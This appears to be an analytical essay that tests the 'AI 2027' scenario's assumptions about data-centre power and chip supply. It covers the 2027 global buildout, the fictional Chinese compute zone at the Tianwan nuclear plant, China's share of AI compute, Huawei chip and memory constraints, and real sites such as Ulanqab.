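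Broader counts of construction give higher totals, but they include data centres unrelated to AI. Arnold reports that 23.1 GW of IT capacity was under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025, 15.9 GW of it in the United States. Work on 3.8 GW began in the third quarter of that year, down 16% from the second. At the pace of those two quarters, work would begin on 15 to 18 GW of IT capacity a year, equivalent to 20 to 24 GW of facility power. Data centres typically take 18 to 24 months to build, so many of the projects started in those quarters should open in 2027.

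Goldman Sachs is more optimistic, forecasting that the United States alone would add 36.3 GW of data-centre capacity in 2027, after 13.6 GW in 2026. These figures seem to allow for delays already, although the article calls the additions "scheduled". The 2026 figure is almost exactly the 2.2 GW that opened in the first quarter plus the 11.5 GW that the analysts expected for the rest of the year after adjusting for late projects. Halving the 36.3 GW to account for delays would therefore count them twice.

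| Basis | What it covers | Power added in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Dean's supplement | AI, worldwide | 33 GW |
| Epoch AI's sites, scaled up, on schedule | AI, worldwide | 19 GW |
| Epoch AI's sites, scaled up, four months late | AI, worldwide | 10–13 GW |
| Same additions as in 2026, from chip sales | AI, worldwide | 25–29 GW |
| Arnold's rate of construction starts | all data centres, worldwide | 20–24 GW |
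| Goldman Sachs, allowing for delays | all data centres, US | 36 GW |

The 19 GW is the middle of a wide range, from 11 to 29 GW, because the database's coverage is so uncertain.

The American part of the forecast looks feasible if Goldman Sachs is right. At 72% of the world total, the United States would need 24 GW of the 33 GW, about two-thirds of the capacity the bank expects to open. The comparison may be unreliable, though, because chip sales imply that the country added 18 to 21 GW of AI power in 2026, more than Goldman Sachs expected for data centres of every kind. Companies may have replaced older servers in existing buildings with many of the AI chips, the bank's figures may leave out cooling, or the estimate from chip sales may be too high.

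The additions in 2026 are probably the best guide to what the industry can do. The 33 GW needed in 2027 is only 14% to 32% more than companies seem to have added in 2026. If they kept building at their 2026 rate, they would finish adding the 33 GW two to four months late, in early 2028. At Epoch AI's typical cost, it would cost about $1 trillion, a third more than the 14 largest operators were expected to invest in everything in 2026. That is a large increase, though smaller than the one they made between 2025 and 2026.

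Dean's total of 62 GW for the end of 2027 is easier to reach, because it requires adding only 12 to 17 GW to what the world probably had at the end of 2026. Even if every site were four months late, the world would end 2027 with 55 to 63 GW.

### Networks and single sites

OpenBrain's computing is spread over linked campuses, so their combined power matters more than the size of any one site. The largest real site in late 2027 would have about 2.1 GW of facility power if Colossus 2 grows as projected. A company could reach OpenBrain's 10 GW with about five sites of that size, or with dozens of smaller ones.

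Much of an AI company's work can easily be split between sites. One site can serve customers while another runs experiments, with little communication between them. With Fairwater, Microsoft wants to go further and make its Georgia and Wisconsin campuses, about 700 miles apart, work as one supercomputer, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. Together the campuses have 1,005 MW of IT power and 1.2 million H100e, but a count of gigawatt sites leaves out both because each has less than 1 GW.

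Single sites matter more for the largest training runs, in which the chips must constantly exchange results. A signal takes at least 5 or 6 milliseconds to cross 700 miles of fibre, thousands of times longer than it takes inside a building. Engineers can reduce the delays by having the sites exchange data less often, but this can make training less efficient. Data Center Frontier calls Fairwater an architectural experiment, and the design alone does not show how well a training run across both campuses would work.

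Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that, on current trends, the largest training run in late 2027 could use about 2.5 million H100e, more than the 1.8 million due at Colossus 2. A run of that size would need linked sites or a campus filled with newer chips.

A company's total can also include chips that do not work well together. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium 2 chips in Indiana and Nvidia's in Memphis, and developers have to adapt their software to each type. Adding the two sites' power gives a fair idea of how many customers Anthropic can serve, but it overstates the largest model the company could train in one run. Similarly, OpenAI and Microsoft probably share Fairwater, so neither can count on all 1,005 MW for a single run.

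## The Chinese zone at the Tianwan nuclear plant

AI 2027 places the Chinese zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, on the coast at Lianyungang in Jiangsu province, but gives no locations for OpenBrain's campuses. The size and construction time of each Tianwan reactor are public, so readers can check the assumptions about the zone against the actual plant.

### The zone's schedule

In the scenario, export controls leave China with about 12% of the world's AI computing by mid-2026, and its leader decides to nationalise AI research. The government founds the zone, which contains DeepCent's data centre and secure homes and offices for researchers. Its power supply, enough for the world's largest centralised cluster, is ready at least a year before the chips. The zone receives more than 80% of China's new chips, and over 90% by the end of the year. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that companies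 had already ordered the remaining chips for other uses.

| Date | AI computing in China | In the zone | Zone's share | Zone's power | Power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 3 million H100e | little or none | about 0% | not given | n/a |
| February 2027 | 5 million H100e | 2 million H100e | 40% | 2 GW | 1,000 W |
| August 2027 | 8.3 million H100e | 5 million H100e | 60% | 4 GW | 800 W |
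| December 2027 | 10 million H100e | 7 million H100e | 70% | not given | n/a |

The national totals for February and August 2027 are calculated from the zone's size and share. The December total is calculated by assuming that China still has 10% of the world's computing, as it does in August. The 70% in the December row comes from a chart in the web version.

The February figure of 2 million H100e seems to include chips that arrived before the zone existed. A footnote derives it from the zone's 80% share of new chips and a doubling of China's stock since early 2026. Doubling to 5 million H100e adds 2.5 million, and 80% of that is 2 million. But the zone dates from mid-2026, when China already had 3 million. China added 2 million H100e after that, and 80% to 90% of those would be 1.6 to 1.8 million, or 32% to 36% of the national total. The error is too small to affect the story. The increase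 from February to August is consistent, since the zone receives 3 million of the 3.3 million H100e that China adds.

The scenario gives no figure for the zone's power capacity in mid-2026, but it must be more than 2 GW, because the zone's chips already draw 2 GW in February 2027 and are not due to use the full capacity until mid-2027 at the earliest. The largest real site, Colossus 2, should have 2.1 GW of facility power and 1.8 million H100e by February 2027. The scenario was therefore about right on the size of the world's largest site, but the real one is in Tennessee rather than China.

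### Whether 2 GW would run the chips

The zone's 1,000 W per H100e is higher than the 725 W that Dean's totals imply for the world's chips at the end of 2026. AI 2027 therefore seems to allow for China's less efficient hardware, but the allowance is much too small for the chips it describes.

According to another footnote, China's stock grew from 1.5 million to 3 million H100e in the year to mid-2026. More than half of the increase came from 2 million Huawei Ascend 910C chips, which the scenario counts as 800,000 H100e. Smuggled Nvidia GB300s added 450,000 H100e, and about a million legally imported chips, such as Nvidia's H20, added the remaining 250,000.

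Huawei sells the 910C in a system called CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 chips by optical cable. heise's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* describes 12 racks of chips and four of network switches, with a reported power draw of about 560 kW, almost four times that of a GB200 rack. The power figure is an estimate rather than a published measurement, and probably comes from *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) for SemiAnalysis.

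Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* puts the system's speed at 300 petaflops. Measured at 16 bits, where an H100 manages 0.99 petaflops, that is 303 H100e:

IT power per chip = 560 kW ÷ 384 = 1,460 W

IT power per H100e = 560 kW ÷ 303 = 1,850 W

Including cooling and losses, at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, each H100e needs 2,200 to 2,600 W, compared with 990 to 1,160 W for a GB200. The ratio is about 2.2, close to the 2.3 in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, while Patel and colleagues give 2.6.

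Huawei's chips look even less efficient by the scenario's count, which treats a 910C as only 0.4 H100e, although its rated speed is worth 0.79. The lower figure may reflect weaker performance in practice, since the scenario links to a report that the 910C runs models at 60% of an H100's speed. At 0.4 H100e per chip, each H100e would need 4,400 to 5,100 W of facility power.

| Chips added in the year to mid-2026 | Number | H100e in the scenario | Facility power |
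|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei 910C | 2 million | 800,000 | 3.5–4.1 GW |
| Smuggled GB300 | 60,000 | 450,000 | 0.3–0.4 GW |
| Legal imports | about 1 million | 250,000 | 0.9–1.0 GW |
| **Total** | | **1.5 million** | **4.7–5.5 GW** |

The row for legal imports assumes that each chip needs half as much power as a full H100, because Nvidia cut these chips down to comply with export rules. The GB300 row assumes that each of the 60,000 units is a pair of AI chips. A pair would fit the scenario's figure of 7.5 H100e per unit, because two chips at 2.5 H100e each make 5 H100e, and the GB300's 1.5-fold gain at 4 bits raises that to 7.5.

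The Huawei chips alone would need about twice the zone's 2 GW. If the zone received the same mix, its 2 million H100e would need 6.2 to 7.3 GW. Counting each 910C at its rated speed lowers this to 4.1 to 4.8 GW, still more than double the scenario's 2 GW, which would run only about 0.5 to 1 million H100e.

Simpler servers would probably reduce the power needed somewhat, since the CloudMatrix has 14 optical transceivers per chip, which use a lot of electricity. Huawei's later chips may also do more per watt. But to reach 1,000 W per H100e by the scenario's count, a 910C would have to run on 400 W including cooling, little more than a quarter of what it uses in a CloudMatrix without cooling.

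The scenario's power figure would be about right if the zone used only Nvidia's Blackwell chips. About 800,000 of them would provide 2 million H100e and need 2.0 to 2.5 GW. But in the scenario, China smuggles in only 60,000 GB300s a year, so most of the zone's chips are not Blackwells.

### The plant in late 2026

Tianwan had seven working reactors by December 2026 and an eighth close to completion.

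| Unit | Reactor type | Gross capacity | Commercial operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | VVER (Russian) | 1,060 MW | 2007 |
| 2 | VVER (Russian) | 1,060 MW | 2007 |
| 3 | VVER (Russian) | 1,126 MW | February 2018 |
| 4 | VVER (Russian) | 1,126 MW | December 2018 |
| 5 | ACPR1000 (Chinese) | 1,118 MW | September 2020 |
| 6 | ACPR1000 (Chinese) | 1,118 MW | June 2021 |
| 7 | VVER-1200 (Russian) | 1,265 MW | 1 December 2026 |
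| 8 | VVER-1200 (Russian) | 1,265 MW | due in 2027 |

The capacities of units 1 and 2 come from Global Energy Monitor's *Tianwan nuclear power plant*. Those of units 3, 5 and 6 come from *Tianwan 3*, *Tianwan 5* and *Tianwan 6* by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. The figure for unit 7 comes from 孙 and 刘 (2026), *田湾核电7号机组正式具备商运条件*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. In the table, units 4 and 8 are assumed to have the same capacities as their twins, units 3 and 7.

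Unit 7 joined the grid on 8 October and finished a 100-hour run at full power on 1 December, according to World Nuclear News' *Seventh unit at Tianwan site commissioned* (2026). At unit 8, engineers completed hot tests in late November, which run the reactor's systems at operating temperatures and pressures before fuel loading. The unit's fuel has already arrived. Unit 7 needed another 11 months after the same tests.

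The table's figures are gross, so they include the electricity the plant itself uses. The amount left for customers is 1,060 MW for unit 3 and 1,100 MW for unit 7.

AI 2027 describes Tianwan in mid-2026 as the largest nuclear power plant in the world, but it will only become the largest when unit 8 starts. World Nuclear News' *Tianwan moves step closer to becoming world's biggest nuclear power plant* (2026) ranks plants by operable capacity and puts Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa first with 8.2 GW and Tianwan second with 7.9 GW. In mid-2026, with six reactors and 6.6 GW, Tianwan would have been fourth, just behind the Chinese plants at Hongyanhe and Fuqing with 6.7 GW each.

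Operable capacity can include reactors that have been shut down for years, as most of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's have been since the aftermath of the 2011 Fukushima accident. Without those reactors, Tianwan would rank first by December, but still not in mid-2026. The scenario's description is correct for mid-2026 only if it includes the two reactors unfinished at that time, which bring the total to 9.1 GW. "AI 2027" may have relied on descriptions of the completed plant.

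### Taking 2 GW from the plant

The zone's 2 GW would be 30% of Tianwan's gross operating capacity in mid-2026, or 25% once unit 7 was running. The 4 GW it draws in August 2027 would be 44% of the completed plant's capacity. With the scenario's chip mix, even the 2 million H100e of February 2027 would need between half and nearly all of Tianwan's output.

Tianwan already supplies customers on the East China grid, and its operator presents unit 7 as a way to make the region's supply more reliable. If the government diverted 2 GW to the zone, other power stations would have to replace it. Coal supplied 61% of China's electricity in 2023, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China*, so coal plants would probably generate much of the replacement power.

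A 2 GW load running continuously uses 17.5 terawatt-hours a year. That is less than 0.2% of what China generated in 2023, but getting that much power to one site is difficult.

The simplest plan would be to reserve units 7 and 8 for the zone. Together they can deliver about 2.2 GW after the plant's own use, and existing customers would keep their current supply. But neither unit was running in mid-2026, and unit 8 will not be ready by February 2027. For its first months, the zone would have to draw on reactors that already serve Jiangsu.

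Other energy projects around Lianyungang would help less than their size suggests. The plant's owner is building a 2 GW solar farm on nearby tidal flats, and by late October 2026 workers had installed 1.54 GW of its panels, according to 新华网's *江苏连云港：中核田湾200万千瓦滩涂光伏示范项目加快推进* (2026). Despite its 2 GW capacity, the finished farm should generate only about 2.2 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 255 MW, which is too little to supply the zone.

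Another nuclear plant, Xuwei, is under construction in the same city. World Nuclear News' *China starts construction of innovative nuclear project* lists two reactors of 1,208 MW and one of 660 MW, designed to supply industry with heat as well as electricity. The government approved them in August 2024. At the pace of Tianwan's recent units, they could not be ready before about 2029.

Tianwan is also committed to supplying heat. Units 3 and 4 provide 670 tonnes of steam an hour under a project described in World Nuclear Association's *Tianwan Nuclear Power Plant Steam Supply*. This steam does not drive the turbines, so the two units can generate less electricity.

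The zone would need almost twice as much substation capacity as Abilene, plus spare transformers so that one failure would not stop the site. A power plant raises its electricity to a high voltage for long-distance lines, and a data centre has to lower it again. Being next to the plant would shorten the power lines, but the zone would still need transformers and switches.

The zone would give off nearly 2 GW of heat, so cooling it would be like cooling one more reactor. Tianwan's unit 3 produces 3,000 MW of heat and converts 1,126 MW of it to electricity, which leaves about 1,900 MW to remove. The sea could absorb the zone's heat, but engineers would have to keep the warm water away from the reactors' intakes, since warmer cooling water makes a power plant less efficient.

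Reactors have to shut down for several weeks at a time for refuelling and maintenance. The operator expects unit 7 to generate nearly 10 terawatt-hours a year, about 90% of what it could produce without stopping, so it would lose the equivalent of about five weeks of output. If the zone relied on units 7 and 8 alone, it could spend around ten weeks a year on half power. Connecting the zone to the whole plant would solve this, because the other reactors could replace the lost power.

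The zone would also need backup power, since a fault can stop a reactor within seconds. Batteries could keep the computers running briefly, but replacing 1 GW for hours or days would take either the grid or a large set of gas or diesel generators. The grid would be much cheaper because it already exists. But if the zone kept a full grid connection, being beside a nuclear plant would matter less, because a 2 GW data centre elsewhere in the region would place much the same demand on the same power stations.

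### Chinese rules on direct supply

A data centre can buy nuclear electricity through the public grid under a contract with the plant, or connect to the plant by a private line. Chinese rules allow grid contracts more readily than private lines. Since a market reform in March 2015, nuclear companies have been able to negotiate prices with customers.

Direct connection was still a goal in 2026. *核能与算力中心低碳协同发展模式初探* (马 and 杨, 2025) compares buying power through the grid with direct supply off the grid. It treats both arrangements as possible future models and describes obstacles in policy, law, technology, cost and the market. 马 and 杨 work for subsidiaries of China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), the group that controls Tianwan.

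A year later, Lu Tiezhong, the chairman of CNNC's listed power company, was still campaigning for the idea. In proposals to a national advisory body in March 2026, Lu argued that nuclear plants should support AI data centres because they supply steady power (Zheng, 2026, *Nuclear power eyed as backbone for surging energy needs of smart tech*). Lu acknowledged that nuclear companies have a commercial interest in this, since data centres would give them a reliable market.

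The price of electricity would not be a serious obstacle. At the usual 60% to 80% of capacity, the zone would use 10.5 to 14 terawatt-hours a year. In 2013, China's planning agency set a wholesale price of 0.43 yuan per kilowatt-hour for new nuclear projects. At that price, the annual bill would be 4.5 to 6 billion yuan, or less than $1 billion. Tianwan's current prices may differ, and grid fees would be extra. Even so, the bill would be small compared with the cost of the data centre, about $60 billion at Epoch AI's typical American price.

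The rules would matter much less in the scenario than they do to a real company. In the scenario, the Chinese government has just nationalised AI research, and the plant's three shareholders are all state-owned: CNNC (50%), China Power Investment Corporation (30%) and Jiangsu Guoxin Group (20%). The government could waive the rules and tell Jiangsu to find other electricity, but it would find it harder to shorten the construction work.

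### Months or years

In the scenario, the power is ready in the same period that the government decides to create the zone. This is plausible if "power capacity in place" means only that the plant can generate enough electricity, but much less plausible if it means that substations and cables are ready to supply a data centre.

The zone also needs buildings, cooling equipment and working chips for 2 GW by February 2027, about eight months after its founding. Colossus 2, the fastest American comparison, had about 0.33 GW at the same stage, a sixth of that amount, and should take almost two years to reach 2.1 GW. At that pace, China would have had to begin work at Tianwan around March 2025, just before AI 2027 came out and more than a year before the decision in the scenario.

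A government could build faster by putting up many halls at once. The whole site would then take not much longer than a single building, as long as there were enough workers, transformers and chillers. But Abilene's first building took 16 months, and at that pace a zone begun in mid-2026 would open in late 2027, after the scenario has it drawing 4 GW. Converting existing buildings would be quicker, as xAI showed at Colossus 1. However, the zone would need about ten parallel conversions, each the size of that site's first phase (139 MW of IT power), and suitable empty buildings close to the plant.

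Building new reactors takes even longer. Tianwan's units 5 and 6 each took about four years and nine months from the start of construction to commercial operation, unit 3 a little over five years, and unit 7 five years and seven months. No reactor ordered after the zone's founding could supply it before the scenario ends, so the zone depends entirely on reactors that China had planned for other customers.

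### What is planned at Tianwan

There is no public evidence of a large AI data centre operating or under construction beside the plant, and no company has announced one there. Reports on unit 7's opening name the East China grid as its customer and do not mention a data centre.

Local officials and companies want to attract a data centre. 紫牛新闻's *“花果山下”AI沙龙* (2026) reports that nuclear, telecoms and data-centre specialists met in Lianyungang in June 2026 to discuss how to combine computing with the city's electricity. They pointed to Tianwan and to the city's 8.76 GW of renewable capacity. One data-centre executive said that few places in China had such rich power resources, and a speaker from the nuclear company cited American technology firms' nuclear deals as a model. But the report still describes direct nuclear supply as a policy barrier to overcome, and it gives no site, size or opening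 date for a data centre at the plant. It mentions a local computing project named after the Monkey King, Wukong, but not how much power the project uses.

A secret 2 GW project is possible, but satellite images would show its cooling equipment and substations. A small computing centre in an ordinary building would be much easier to miss.

A more concrete plan in Jiangsu is for Dongtai, farther down the coast, where the data-centre company GDS signed an agreement in August 2026 for a 300 MW AI data centre, according to 紫牛新闻. The data centre would have less than a sixth of the zone's forecast power in February 2027, and local plans call for wind and solar electricity. Dongtai's promoters cite a national requirement that new computing facilities in designated hubs get at least 80% of their electricity from green sources. They also expect cooling with natural bodies of water to use over 40% less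 energy than air cooling. A data centre on the coast at Tianwan could have the same advantage.

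## Where China has built its AI data centres

AI 2027 assumes that China keeps about 12% of the world's AI computing despite export controls, and that from mid-2026 its government sends most new chips to a single site. The 12% figure was a fair estimate for the end of 2025, although the share probably fell during 2026. Nothing like the single site exists so far, because Chinese companies have spread their chips over many places.

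### China's share at the end of 2025

The most direct estimate uses customs records and Chinese chip production figures. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has ended up in China, including China's own chips. Chip companies had sold 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, so China's share would be about 2 million, slightly more than OpenAI alone used.

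Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. This also implies a total of about 2 million H100e. In AI 2027, China's stock passes 2 million at about the same time.

Smuggling is the most uncertain part of this total. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 H100e, which Epoch AI describes as a quarter of what China made itself or bought legally, so the legal and domestic part is about 1.2 million. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled, which would put China's total between 1.5 and 2.8 million, or 7% to 14% of the world's. Trade statistics suggest that a lot of smuggling goes undetected. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6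 billion of exports.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and cloud rentals to get about 2.7 million H100e. A ChinaTalk colleague, who had not seen that number, estimated how much computing China's AI services need and got 2.8 million. The second method involves much more guesswork, and its author accepts that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel.

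ChinaTalk's higher total includes chips that Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers, so some of those chips are outside China. Dean also counted some foreign chips. For late 2024, the supplement estimates that China used 14% of the world's AI compute. This combines the 9% that four large Chinese technology companies owned with about half of the 9% that the "rest of the world" owned. Dean included the second group because many of its chips were in Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese companies probably used them. The same calculation gives 10.5% for 2027, but the supplement has about 13%. Dean may have added smuggled chips that belong to other Chinese organisations.

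Nobody knows how much computing Chinese companies rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper figure is nearly half of all the AI computing sold by the end of 2025, so it is better read as a ceiling than as an estimate. One large foreign site is a campus in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, owned by DayOne, which began as the overseas arm of the Chinese company GDS. In September, Epoch AI put the campus at 240 MW of IT power and projected 473 MW for October, more than twice as much as any of the Chinese sites described below. Epoch AI does not name the campus's users.

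Only chips inside China matter for AI 2027's zone, because the government could not move rented chips from Malaysia to Jiangsu. The 10% figure is therefore better, and the scenario's 12% was slightly too high.

### Why the share probably fell in 2026

China's own production of AI chips is small. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e, about 25 times as much.

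If all of Huawei's chips stay in China, they raise the country's stock from 2 million to 2.9 million H100e by the end of 2026. Imports, smuggling and other Chinese chip designers would add to that. China would need 5.2 million H100e to keep a 10% share of the roughly 52 million sold worldwide by then, so it would have to add more than three and a half times Huawei's output. If Huawei supplied half of China's new computing that year, China would end 2026 with about 3.8 million H100e, or 7% of the world total.

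| Date | AI 2027 | Huawei's output only | Huawei supplying half of new computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about 2.1 million H100e | 2.0 million | 2.0 million |
| Mid-2026 | 3 million | 2.4 million | 2.9 million |
| End of 2026 | about 4.4 million | 2.9 million | 3.8 million |

The scenario's figures for the two year-ends are interpolated. Its mid-2026 figure of 3 million looks plausible, if a little high. The gap is wider for the share than for the number of chips, because the rest of the world bought more than Dean expected.

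Legal imports could change this picture more than anything else. Nvidia's H200 is an H100 with more memory, so a million of them would add a million H100e, more than Huawei's whole output for the year. IFP, an American policy institute, reports that Nvidia had redirected production capacity from the H200 to its newer Rubin chips. In mid-March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive said the company would restart H200 production for Chinese customers, after getting approval from Chinese regulators. American officials must also check whether each Chinese order would take chips away from American buyers. The Chinese government was an obstacle to these imports for a time, unlike in AI 2027, where it wants every chip it can get.

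The scenario included 2 million Ascend 910Cs for the year to mid-2026, more than Huawei made. Huawei produced 800,000 AI chips of all types in 2025, and if production was steady within each year, it made about 1.15 million in the year to mid-2026. At Epoch AI's 2026 average of 0.59 H100e per chip, those chips amount to about 680,000 H100e. This is fairly close to the scenario's 800,000 because AI 2027 underestimated the computing power of each chip, which offset most of its overestimate of the number of chips.

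### The shortage of memory

High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's chip output, according to Epoch AI. China's leading memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce it in volume, so Huawei has had to design its chips around the memory it could get.

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower type, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign, stockpiled or smuggled |
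| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | foreign, smuggled |

About a third of the year's chips therefore depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by linking more of them together. Its newest system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can join up to 8,192 chips, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Good connections help China run large models, but they don't increase the supply of chips. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, an online discussion of an earlier Huawei system, argues that low chip production keeps China out of a race on AI 2027's timetable unless export controls loosen or fail.

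That is a serious problem for the scenario's 2027 figures. In AI 2027, China has about 10 million H100e by December 2027. If it had 3.8 million at the end of 2026, it would have to add more than 6 million in a year. Doing this with imported H200s would take more than 6 million chips, while Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips of all kinds worldwide in 2026. Newer chips would reduce the number, but China would need permission to buy them or a way to smuggle them in bulk.

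### Eight hubs instead of one zone

Since 2022, the Chinese government has encouraged companies to build data centres in eight national computing hubs under a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing". According to Global Neighbours' *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*, the programme is meant to move data centres from the crowded east to western regions with spare land, wind and sunshine.

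Several of these places were attracting data centres before the programme began. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* dates the start of development in Guizhou to 2013 and Inner Mongolia's provincial plan to 2016. Alibaba invested early in Zhangjiakou, near Beijing. The programme expanded these sites and led to newer ones farther west, such as Qingyang and Zhongwei.

Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes plans for sites in other regions, mostly Xinjiang and Qinghai. Together, the sites would hold fewer H100e than the VNET campus below, even if the developers could get all the chips.

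Epoch AI has published detailed estimates for three large Chinese sites in *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026). VNET, a data-centre company, built the first site, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may be using it.

| Site | Capacity reached | IT power | H100e | IT power per H100e | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | December 2025 | 221 MW | 123,000 | 1,800 W | Huawei 910C |
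| Huawei, Horinger | August 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2,100 W | Huawei 910B and 910C |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | January 2026 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 5,300 W | Nvidia H20 |
| **Total** | | **560 MW** | **236,000** | **2,400 W** | |

The three sites together have almost as much IT power as Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Georgia (636 MW), but less than a third of its computing capacity. Alibaba's site is the least efficient because it relies on Nvidia's cut-down H20 chips.

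None of the three sites is close to the zone's size. Epoch AI expects another building to open at Horinger in late December 2026, bringing that site to 216 MW and 104,000 H100e. VNET's campus should reach 700 MW of IT power and 388,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2027. AI 2027 has 5 million H100e in the zone at about that time, 13 times as many as at VNET's campus.

New chips in China are also going to more than one place. Huawei's own data centre at Horinger gained the equivalent of 62,000 H100s between January and August 2026, only 7% of the computing power that Huawei expected to produce that year. In the AI 2027 scenario, the zone receives more than 80% of all new chips in China.

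### Ulanqab

Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 kilometres from Beijing, is the closest thing to a Chinese computing zone. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that the city had attracted 84 data-centre projects by the end of 2025. In the first half of 2026, its data services used 4 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, 85% more than a year earlier.

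That is an average of 0.92 GW. With another year of growth at the same rate, the average would be 1.7 GW in the first half of 2027. If that average is the usual 60% to 80% of capacity, Ulanqab could have 2.1 to 2.8 GW of facility power by then, about as much as the scenario's zone has in February 2027. So the scenario was roughly right about how much data-centre power China could gather in one area.

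However, the electricity supplies many rival companies, and some of it runs ordinary cloud services. There is also much less AI computing than in the zone. Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026) gives 363,000 petaflops for the whole of Inner Mongolia in August 2026, without specifying the number format. At 16 bits, this is about 367,000 H100e, or roughly an eighth of China's total. The 16-bit reading is more likely, because at 8 bits the figure would be only 183,000 H100e, less than Epoch AI's combined estimate for the VNET and Huawei sites.

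Two announced projects at Ulanqab are large enough to resemble the zone. Envision, a green energy company, opened its Galaxy Campus there on 6 August 2026. *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, calls it China's largest AI computing park. The 2 GW reported in the article is the campus's planned total, and the article does not say how much was working on opening day. In the months before, all of Ulanqab's data services together used less than 1 GW on average.

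DeepSeek, the real company whose name most resembles DeepCent's, plans a 1 GW campus in the city. The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says part of it should begin operating by the end of 2027. DeepSeek has not announced the project, and its chip supplier is unknown. If the campus used Huawei's chips, which need 2,200 to 2,600 W of facility power per H100e, the full gigawatt would support 385,000 to 455,000 H100e. That is less than a tenth of the 7 million H100e forecast for the zone by December 2027.

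### Government plans

The Chinese government has begun to plan computing and electricity together, as it does in AI 2027. A July analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that the country's 15th Five-Year Plan treats computing as a new electricity load that should be connected to clean power. The plan promotes "green direct connection", in which a data centre takes power straight from a clean source. The previous plan did not mention this. Carnegie thinks the government also wants data centres to use up surplus wind and solar power in the west.

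This policy is national, but it gives companies reasons to build in several western regions rather than at one plant. Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026* lists a more centralised proposal, a June 2026 draft from the national planning agency. Under it, three state-owned telecoms companies would build a network of AI data centres with Huawei chips. The draft resembles the scenario in its use of state companies and domestic hardware, but it was still at the planning stage and would spread the data centres across all eight hubs.

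The proposed nuclear-powered computing zone at Changjiang, on the island of Hainan, is closer to AI 2027's idea, but it is only a proposal.

### Chips or electricity

Chips appear to limit China's AI computing much more than electricity does. The Europe 2031 project's *Compute Forecast* cites an Epoch AI estimate that China has 11.5% of the world's AI computing, measured in gigawatts. With a world total of 45 to 50 GW, that share is 5 to 6 GW. At normal levels of use, it would take less than 0.5% of the electricity China generated in 2023, while AI takes perhaps 4% or 5% of America's.

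China as a whole could power even the scenario's 10 million H100e. If all of that compute came from Huawei chips, it would need 22 to 26 GW. Running at full load for a year, the chips would use a little over 2% of the electricity China generated in 2023. Electricity is also cheap where companies are building. Xinhua reports prices as low as 0.35 yuan (about 5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour in Inner Mongolia.

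Many data-centre halls also seem to lack equipment or customers. Zhang (2026) reports in *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging* that developers at one industrial zone in Ulanqab had built 720,000 server racks by October but were operating only 460,000. A chip shortage would explain the gap, but so would slow installation or weak demand for ordinary cloud services.

Money is another constraint. Chan's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee in April 2026 attributes Chinese AI companies' lack of computing power to both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

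Electricity can still limit individual sites. Wind and solar made up nearly 48% of China's generating capacity by March 2026, and their output varies with the weather. As Global Neighbours explains, grid operators have to balance this variable supply against the large, changing demand of AI data centres. Huawei's less efficient chips make that harder by raising each site's demand.

### What the missing sites could change

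Outside researchers have located only a small part of China's AI computing. The three sites in the table hold about 8% of the 2.9 million H100e that China probably had in mid-2026. Epoch AI's database covers 46% of AI computing worldwide.

Estimates for the known sites can also change a lot. In September 2026, Epoch AI still estimated Horinger's power in February at 150 MW. By November, it had cut the February figure to 42 MW because satellite images from March showed a crane over one building and no water vapour from its cooling towers. The earlier estimate was more than three times the revised one, a difference far outside Epoch AI's usual margin of error. The latest high-resolution image of VNET's campus dates from May 2026, so the 221 MW figure could now be too low.

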